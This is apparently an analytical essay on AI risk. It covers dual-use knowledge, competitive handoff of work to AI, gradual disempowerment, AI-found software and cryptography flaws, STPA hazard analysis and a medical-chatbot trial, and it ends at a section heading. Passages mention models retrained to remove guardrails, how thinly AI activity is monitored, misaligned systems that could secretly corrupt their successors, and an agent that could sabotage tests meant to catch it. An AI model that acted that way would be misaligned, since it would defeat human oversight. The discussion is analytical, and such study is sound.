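Developers try to make models refuse dangerous requests by adding guardrails. Nielsen thinks these are unstable. Researchers led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available language model to give far more help with dangerous biology. Armed forces, drug companies and open-source groups may also have reasons to build models with fewer restrictions. Developers making a model more knowledgeable have a fixed target in reality, but the line between safe and dangerous answers depends on social agreement, which shifts.

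A perfectly obedient AI system could still lead to disaster, because it would also obey users with destructive aims. Nielsen (2024) wrote in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that an entirely obedient but extraordinarily powerful system could do great damage on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult. He therefore thinks the amount of power a system confers matters more than who controls it.

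Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI system to making matches "safe". Societies control fire mainly by changing what surrounds the match. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection, roughly five times the $55 billion it lost to fires. Together these came to about 1.9 percent of national output. He calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", and expects it to be slower and more expensive than aligning the systems themselves.

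The comparison is a little unfair to product design, because safety matches, which light only on a prepared strip, do prevent accidental fires. But they don't stop arsonists, and Nielsen's argument is strongest when somebody wants to do harm.

### Safety that the market supplies

Nielsen also argues that work on alignment may bring the danger closer. He describes much of it as "market-supplied safety", meaning safety measures that companies have a commercial reason to develop. Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, Tay, quickly learned to post racial slurs. Such failures gave companies a reason to adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for the general public. ChatGPT's success then drew enormous sums of money and many talented people into a race to build more powerful systems.

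Markets can supply safety well. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, because a crash is immediate, visible and ruinous for the airline. Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with cigarettes, or falls on people outside the transaction, as with polluted rivers. Leaded petrol had both problems. Nielsen expects many dangers of superintelligence to have both too, because harmful capabilities may go unnoticed in a model for years and no single company will be clearly responsible for what others do with those capabilities.

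Alignment makes AI easier to sell, and the revenue funds more capable systems, which speed up the discovery of dangerous techniques. These techniques then spread to people who do not accept the guardrails, while defences that depend on laws, buildings and public agencies improve much more slowly.

The history of RLHF makes the first step believable, but it is only one case, and companies might have found another way to make chatbots presentable. Nielsen's criticism of individual researchers is less convincing. He fears that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. But he also says the world always has enough people willing to do what the market rewards. If so, a company could soon replace any researcher who left, and each researcher's contribution to the acceleration would be small.

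The weakest step in the argument, near its end, is the assumption that someone will discover a technique that is cheap, catastrophic and hard to defend against, which is roughly what the vulnerable world hypothesis predicts. Nielsen thinks this is likely, but he admits that his reasoning rests partly on toy models and that an acquaintance he greatly respects considers it extremely unlikely. Knowledge alone is also not enough if a weapon needs scarce materials, as nuclear bombs do. Nielsen says the best objection to his view is that institutions can control equipment, screen orders and police the few people who want to cause mass death. He replies that this will work only if capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

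### Decisions that nobody wanted to give up

Competition can lead people to give up control even when none of them wants to. As an invented example, suppose two AI companies share a market worth 10. Each can have people approve its important decisions, or let its AI systems make them, which is faster. A company that hands over alone captures 9 of the 10, but handing over also brings an expected loss of 2 from mistakes that nobody catches. One company's results are then:

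| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps human approval | 5 | 1 |
| Company hands over | 7 | 3 |

Each company does better by handing over, whatever its rival does, so both hand over and get 3, although both would get 5 if they both kept human approval. A penalty of more than 2 for handing over would make keeping human approval the better choice for each.

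Something like this may be happening in AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how AI companies are delegating work to AI, then the review of that work, and eventually decisions. AI now writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Anthropic's monitoring software flags one or two of every thousand records of AI activity, or about 100,000 a week. People review about 50 of these, which is at most about one in a million of all records. Between February and August 2026, the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI "leads" rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent.

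The pressure grows as automation proceeds. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share p of a process becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When s is very large, the speedup is close to 1/(1 − p). Automating 90 percent of the work makes the process at most 10 times as fast, automating 95 percent at most 20 times, and automating 99 percent at most 100 times. The last few steps that people perform therefore slow the company down the most. Anthropic reports that sessions of its model Claude spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Removing the wait would make them about five times as fast.

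Direct evidence that rivalry makes people less careful is thinner. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, links competitive pressure to less time for governance inside companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

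The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often with a maximum risk of 90 percent as with 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the opponent's last move. In the baseline case of the fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high right after the opponent made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two full models.

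Every pair in the experiment competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a race. It may also understate the problem, because the risk fell only on the player who took it. If an AI company caused a disaster, much of the harm would fall on other people.

Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned systems, which could secretly corrupt their successors. Obedient systems remove that danger, but people could still give them bad instructions and would have less time and understanding to notice the mistake. A government might tell its defence software to respond to any attack before the enemy can strike again. The software could follow that order exactly after a false alarm, as people could now under prompt-launch procedures. Rivals' systems could also affect one another in ways that neither side had tested.

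The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that competition prevents anyone from holding back. Pistillo and colleagues find that decision-making is the least advanced part of the handoff. People still set the general direction of research and decide whether to release a model. Few companies are involved, so they are easier to regulate than millions of drivers or farmers. Airlines also compete fiercely, and their safety has improved. Liability laws and inspections could give AI companies similar reasons to be careful. Rivalry between states is harder to deal with because no higher authority can penalize them for carelessness.

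### Institutions that no longer need people

People can also lose influence gradually, without anyone racing towards a particular goal. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately put pressure on them by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But these institutions also depend on people for labour and thought, so they have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove that reason.

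In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Governments would collect more tax from AI profits and less from wages, so they would lose less by neglecting schools or ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which rely largely on revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Automated police and armies would also contain fewer people who could refuse an order.

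Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. But if AI systems spread and sustained an ideology, it would no longer need healthy human followers to survive.

Each change could make the others worse. Companies that profit from automation could spend their profits lobbying against limits on it. If the state instead taxed those companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say over anything important. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

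This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. A manager who asks for lower costs and a minister who asks for a more efficient office could both get what they asked for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that individually reasonable decisions to delegate could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions.

More competition would not necessarily restore people's bargaining power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a formal model in which competition among AI systems for human cooperation raises people's share of the gains. But the value of that cooperation falls to zero once the systems no longer depend on people, however many systems there are. The AI systems in the model have their own goals, but the same reasoning would apply to companies that own obedient systems, because competition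 among employers pushes up wages only if they need workers.

The weakest step in this chain is the claim that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but no feedback that counteracts the harm. He thinks people would notice and organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters did when they contested the use of AI in 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

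The objection is sound, but how the conflict would end is still uncertain. Jedlička himself says the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest harder. If countries did diverge, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least influence. Much therefore depends on whether people resist before they lose their leverage.

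Oil states are only a rough guide to what would happen if a state could do without its citizens' work, because no country has yet been in that position. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state gets a large income from another source. But Norway still needs nearly all its citizens to run its hospitals, schools and businesses.

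Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the stronger the temptation to evade it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Software flaws found and fixed

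The danger of any of these routes depends on how quickly societies adapt, and some early measurements of this come from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its model Mythos to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them.

By early November, the ledger contained 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security firm VulnCheck. The firm counted nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 new fixes since September.

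Those totals exaggerate the failure to repair, because people can't fix a flaw before they hear about it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a better basis for comparison, the 4,866 further flaws reported to the people who maintain the software. These maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them, compared with 0.6 percent of all findings. Some reports were wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner. Reading false alarms takes time that maintainers could have spent on repairs.

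The ledger also leaves out much of the defensive work, including flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). In a May progress report, Anthropic wrote that one Palo Alto Networks release had contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic is reporting its own partners' successes, but they are plausible because large firms can pay engineers to check reports and write fixes, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

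VulnCheck linked real attacks to only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. The backlog is therefore better evidence that repairs are not keeping up than that a disaster is under way.

### Encryption that takes years to replace

The same gap exists in cryptography, on a longer timescale. Banks, governments and messaging services rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Many are now moving to lattice cryptography, which uses problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions and should withstand future quantum computers.

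On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal Claude model. One describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers found in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the main US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue the move. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in its standards.

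That same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

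The official reassurance concerns the present, whereas the difficulty is how long a replacement takes. NIST began its search for quantum-resistant standards in 2016 and published the first ones in 2024. In 2022 the US government set itself the goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Data is at risk if:

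x + y > z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the replacement takes, and z is the time until someone can break the old system. If medical records must stay secret for 10 years and the replacement takes 8, the old system must stay unbroken for 18 years. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them after a breakthrough, so replacing the system later does not protect messages already stored. An AI discovery can shorten z suddenly, but y also depends on budgets, contracts and old equipment.

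The episode fits Nielsen's account of dual-use knowledge. None of it required a disobedient AI, and the same line of research produced both an attack and evidence of security. But institutions also responded before any known disaster. Restricting the findings gains some time, though other researchers with similar models may rediscover them.

### Whether slow adoption gives people time

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), the computer scientists who argued that safety is not a model property, also offer a more reassuring picture of AI's future in *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe AI as "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform society, but through familiar processes. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish inventing a method from creating useful products and from the spread of those products through society. A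 model can improve overnight, but a hospital or court that wants to use it must still find a product that works, train its staff and change its procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can remain in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, in a passage that the blogger oliviahelens quotes in a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*.

Evidence from 2026 gives this view mixed support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Yet Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). People can start using a product within minutes,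 but employers take longer to reorganise work around it. AI companies are an exception. AI-led research has grown rapidly at Anthropic, for example, but these companies have the most expertise and face the fewest obstacles.

Slow adoption of AI is most reassuring about the gradual loss of human influence, because institutions can stop needing people only after they have adopted AI widely. It is less reassuring about competition in AI research, where adoption is already fast, and least reassuring about dangerous knowledge. A small group that wants to attack computer networks does not have to wait for hospitals and courts to adopt AI, but slow adoption does delay the defences, which must reach every vulnerable machine.

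### Why alignment is still necessary

Nielsen sees alignment as one part of the larger task of making AI safe for humanity, and he does not conclude that developers should leave AI systems unaligned. He compares alignment to arm strength in swimmers, who need strong arms to reach the Olympics but will not get there by training only their arms.

Pistillo and colleagues quote leaders of AI companies who admit that no laboratory has sufficiently solved alignment. The market has supplied polite chatbots, but not yet a reliable way to tell whether a capable system is hiding its aims. That kind of alignment work may be less plentiful than Nielsen's argument assumes. Without it, people would face the dangers of obedient and disobedient systems at once, and an AI agent that helps build its successors could sabotage the tests meant to catch it.

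Nielsen proposes that people choosing what to work on ask whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. The question is useful, but some projects do both. Glasswing makes Anthropic's model more valuable and also finds flaws that attackers might otherwise find first. The public would benefit more if someone also paid open-source maintainers to check the reports and fix the flaws.

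## Analysing hazards before a technology is used

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Hazard analysis is the search for such states, ideally while the technology is still being planned and is easy to change. Analysts use traditional methods mainly to look for parts that might break. With a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they also look for ways in which working parts and the people around them could cause harm together.

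### Multiplying the failures of parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part could fail and work out what each failure would do to the whole system. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. Engineers estimate the accident's probability by adding the probabilities of rare failures if any one of them would be enough to cause it, and multiplying them if several must happen together.

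Multiplying can produce very reassuring numbers. Suppose a boiler has two safeguards against excess pressure, a relief valve and an automatic shut-off, and each fails once in 10,000 uses. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a technician who set them with the same faulty gauge. The chance is then about:

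1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100,000

Setting both safeguards with the same gauge makes a double failure a thousand times as likely as calculated. With a million uses a year, the operator would expect ten double failures a year instead of one in a century. A third safeguard set with the same gauge would lower the calculated risk to one in a trillion but would not reduce the real risk from the gauge. An engineer can add the shared cause to the fault tree as a separate branch only if they have thought of it.

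Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give a real example from aviation. The manufacturer of a lithium-ion aircraft battery had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Fans and valves should have cleared the smoke from one of them, but the malfunction that produced the smoke also cut the power to the valves.

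Failure probabilities also suit some causes better than others. Engineers can measure how fast metal corrodes and switches wear out, but software does not wear out, and people's mistakes depend heavily on their circumstances. A tree of failures also misses accidents in which no part fails. On the Mars Polar Lander, sensors in the legs produced a false signal as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. As with Ariane 5, the software did what its specification required. It treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

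A milder case occurred in Washington State, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices correctly detected movement and disabled the cars. The cars then blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson based STPA on the idea that safety is a problem of control. Pilots, computer programs, managers and regulators are all controllers, because they give commands and receive feedback about the results. Each controller relies on a picture of the situation, which may be wrong. A driver who thinks a car is in park when it is in reverse can cause an accident even though the car works perfectly.

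The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Reversing the hazard gives a rule that the design must enforce.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom or what, and what feedback they get.
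3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might not take effect.

### An AI agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent compares each invoice with the firm's order and prepares the payment. A manager approves the payment, and the agent sends it to the bank. A finance director sets the manager's targets.

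The firm wants to avoid two losses, stolen money and suppliers who stop delivering. One hazard is a payment on its way to an account that does not belong to the supplier. This is not yet a loss, because the bank might still stop the payment. Another is a valid invoice still unpaid after its due date.

Drawing the control structure is enough to reveal two gaps. The manager sees the agent's one-line summary instead of the invoice, and the director can see how quickly the manager approves payments but not how carefully.

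The third step produces a table such as this one:

| Type of unsafe action | Agent sends a payment | Manager approves a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | A valid invoice goes unpaid | A valid payment waits past its due date |
| Given when unsafe | Money goes to a fraudster's account | The manager approves a fraudulent invoice |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the manager has approved | The manager approves before the goods have arrived |
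| Wrong duration | Monthly payments continue after a contract ends | A standing approval continues after a supplier's account changes |

The fourth step is to ask why a manager would approve a fraudulent invoice. In the first month, the manager opens all 600 invoices and finds no mistakes. The director praises fast approvals. By the third month, the manager approves nearly everything based on the summary. Then a fraudster breaks into a supplier's email and sends a copy of a real invoice with a new account number. The amount and order number are correct, and nobody has told the agent to check the account. The summary reads "matches order", so the manager approves the invoice and the money goes to the fraudster.

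The agent followed its instructions but the manager did not, which was predictable given months of correct summaries and a target for speed. A fault tree might treat the agent and the manager as independent safeguards that each miss one bad invoice in 10,000, so that the chance of both missing it is 1 in 100 million. If the manager now properly examines only one payment in 20, that chance is about 1 in 10,500. The manager's attention also depends on the agent's record, because a more reliable agent gives the manager less reason to look. Multiplying two fixed failure rates leaves out this feedback.

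A safe command can also come too late to work. If the bank took the day's payments at four and the manager notices the fraud at ten past, rejecting the payment has no effect.

The firm could highlight changed account numbers on the manager's screen. It could also plant a few false invoices each month, so that the director learns whether anyone is still checking. A stronger remedy would be to let the agent pay only accounts that another employee has confirmed by phoning the supplier on a known number. An emailed request would then no longer be enough to make the agent pay a new account.

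Perrow's theory of normal accidents is a reason to be wary of extra checks, since they make a system more complex. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in answering that added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. The best remedy is to redesign the system to remove the hazard, which can reduce both danger and complexity.

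### The pilots Boeing assumed

The safety of the Boeing 737 MAX depended heavily on an assumption about people. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

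Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS pushed the nose down for no reason. They rated this hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because they assumed that pilots would recognise a familiar fault and respond within about four seconds. This assumption influenced how MCAS got its data. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, the rating was too low to require a backup such as a second sensor.

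Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the simulated stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. The pilots felt the controls grow heavy and saw the nose drop, but they did not get the other warnings that a bad sensor sets off on the real aircraft. These included a shaking control column, which warns that the wing is about to lose lift, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

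On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, and the system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few pushes, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently switched the motor off too, but the nose was still hard to hold up, and they seem to have turned the motor back on shortly before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died. The pilots on all three flights responded differently from how Boeing had assumed they would.

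The crashes were not strictly interaction failures, because a sensor gave false readings. But testing the sensor, software or stabiliser alone could not have shown how a crew would cope with all the warnings at once. An STPA analyst would have treated the crew as a controller, asked what would happen if they switched off the motor too late, and looked for misleading feedback that might delay them. This is easy to say in hindsight, and Boeing already had evidence that its assumption was unsafe.

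In simulator tests in 2012, one pilot reacted in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

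The FAA made a similar assumption after the first crash. It concluded that 99 of 100 crews who followed its new instructions could react successfully within ten seconds, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. It also estimated that the aircraft could have up to 15 more fatal accidents over its service life if nobody corrected the problem, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

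### Hazards that people already knew about

Kroll and colleagues think this pattern is common. Their *Unsafe at any AUC* reviews disasters including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They conclude that the hazards were often well known beforehand, but that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. They point to business pressure at Boeing, which argued to regulators that a version of MCAS had worked well on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways. For example, the tanker's version used two sensors.

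Silicon Valley Bank is an even clearer case, because its own analysts' test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The risk department responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by depositors destroyed it.

These cases show that an organisation can recognise a hazard and still let it kill people, but they do not show what proportion of hazards people recognise in advance. After a disaster, investigators search the files for warnings, and a large organisation will usually have some. Nobody searches as hard for warnings that turned out to be groundless, or for dangers that managers quietly fixed.

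Even so, a better method would not have helped much at the bank, because the failure was in the response to the analysis, which had worked. Appointing an official critic may not be enough either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or others saw it as a formality.

Kroll and colleagues find a more promising model in the way large internet companies keep their services running. Leaders agree in advance how much disruption they will tolerate, and engineers can delay new features once a service exceeds that limit. Leaders can still overrule them, but this is deliberately made difficult. The firm with the AI agent could decide in advance that the agent will stop paying new accounts if the manager misses two planted invoices in a month. This is easier to decide before angry suppliers are waiting to be paid. Kroll and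 colleagues add that firms usually want to avoid downtime anyway. Where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, they expect that regulators will have to apply the pressure.

### Evidence for STPA and its use on AI

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. In some of these comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA identified the cause. These blind tests would be the best evidence for STPA, but the handbook gives no details of them, and Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves. Finding more scenarios also does not necessarily make an analysis more useful.

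In a pilot project at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found several defects. Finding these defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas also co-wrote the account of this project, so it is not independent evidence.

AI researchers have adapted the method more than they have tested it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turns STPA into a guideline for AI developers and notes that little empirical work exists on analysing the hazards of whole AI systems. An earlier study led by Rismani, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), examined how well safety engineering methods suit machine learning. Kroll and colleagues cite that earlier study as evidence that practitioners struggle to connect controls on individual components with hazards of the whole system.

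Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published scenario about an AI agent and found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that an unstructured discussion might miss. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them. At the time, leading AI companies' safety frameworks described workshops and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. The study was a demonstration on paper, and Mylius recommends that a company try the method on a real system, record the cost and compare the results with those of its existing process.

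Machine learning also complicates the method. In an ordinary system, engineers can match each step to parts they designed. *RL-STPA* (2026) has to reinterpret the steps for systems that learn by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, because their behaviour comes from a trained network rather than hand-written rules.

Some teams now use language models to do the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to these tools and finds that they introduce hazards of their own. Someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system, or a tool could email its report before errors were resolved. An engineer who stopped checking these reports would be in much the same position as the manager who stopped reading invoices.

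Other researchers use STPA to study how people could lose control of AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) likewise traces how a correct command could fail to take effect.

Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of much of the wider debate about such risks. They refuse to treat AI as a danger in its own right, or to speculate about risk from technology that nobody has built. Their main worry is that talk of risk "from AI" distracts people from how parts interact in real systems. This is partly right as advice to an analyst, who cannot draw a control structure for a model with no users, no permissions and no connection to anything else. But it is a poor reason to ignore systems that do not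 exist yet. Leveson and Thomas say STPA is most efficient before engineers have settled the design, and an analyst can draw the control structure of a future AI agent, including its permissions and supervisors, as easily as that of an aircraft that has not been built.

### What the diagrams leave out

The results depend heavily on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers can partly control. A maker of infant formula controls where it sells and what its saleswomen tell mothers, but not the water in village wells. An analyst who included the sales force as well as the factory would soon identify promoting formula to a family without clean water as an unsafe action, though the company paying for the analysis may prefer a narrower boundary.

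Leveson and Thomas also say that the four types of unsafe action are provably complete, meaning that any unsafe use of a listed command will fit one of the types. The analyst may still have missed some commands, or some circumstances in which a command becomes unsafe.

STPA does not produce a probability either. It is a worst-case method, so analysts keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard should catch it. In the invoice example, three controllers with five commands each would produce 60 boxes, some with several scenarios. The analyst can rank these by how serious the loss would be, but not by how often they are likely to happen. The firm would not learn whether to expect fraud every week or once a decade, or whether planted invoices would prevent more of it than telephone calls.

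Leveson argues that such probabilities are unknowable, and Mylius thinks expert judgment may be the best available guide where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. The boiler example partly supports them, since a false figure of one in 100 million could be worse than none. But a firm with a limited budget still has to choose among remedies, which requires at least a rough idea of how often failures occur. The older methods can estimate this for valves and switches with long service records, as long as the analyst looks for shared causes of failure.

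Political effects are the hardest to draw as control loops, which need somebody with a goal, some authority and feedback that arrives in time. Large social systems can fit this form. For example, one researcher analysed the 2008 financial crisis using a method related to STPA and designed for investigating past accidents, but the researcher already knew which institutions mattered. If people gradually lose influence to AI, the cause may be thousands of managers who each delegate a little more, with no single harmful command to analyse. Voters may get useful feedback years too late, and they may disagree about whether the change is a loss.

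In an arms race, the diagram would show two governments with nobody above them. This usefully identifies a missing controller, but it does not predict what either government will do. Kroll and colleagues also ask whether describing social harms in engineering terms would leave out much of what people care about. They warn that the more detailed such a model becomes, the more easily people may mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

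## Trials with real users and gradual release

Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds, but some took much longer. Every hazard analysis contains similar assumptions about what people will do. Researchers can check them in a trial by giving the technology to people who resemble its future users and measuring how well they use it.

A single measurement is not enough to detect an interaction failure, since a bad result could come from a poor tool, a hard task or the way people use the tool. Researchers can tell these apart by setting the same task for the tool alone, for people without it and for people with it:

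loss in interaction = (result of the tool alone) − (result of people using it)

benefit of the tool = (result of people using it) − (result of people without it)

If the loss is large, the tool can do something that its users are not getting from it. If the benefit is zero or negative, users would have done at least as well without the tool. The researchers should also assign people to groups at random, because those who choose a new tool may differ from those who avoid it.

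### A trial of medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used this design to test whether AI chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common problems such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

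The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, who each played the patient in one or two scenarios. Three groups had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, with one language model per group. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models.

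| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | mid to high 40s | about 43% |

The chatbot users did worse than the control group. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the table's approximate figure for the control group is calculated from this ratio. The chatbot users also named a relevant condition more than 60 percentage points less often than the chatbots did when tested alone.

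Choosing the right course of action matters more to a patient than identifying the illness, because a patient can go to the right place without knowing what the illness is called. People using the models chose correctly only about 12 points less often than the models did alone, partly because the models alone were wrong so often. For Llama 3, the difference was not statistically significant. Using a chatbot made no measurable difference compared with the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

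The participants were not ill or frightened, and they were paid £2.25 to answer. Real patients might try harder, or might describe their symptoms less clearly because they are in pain.

### Where the conversations broke down

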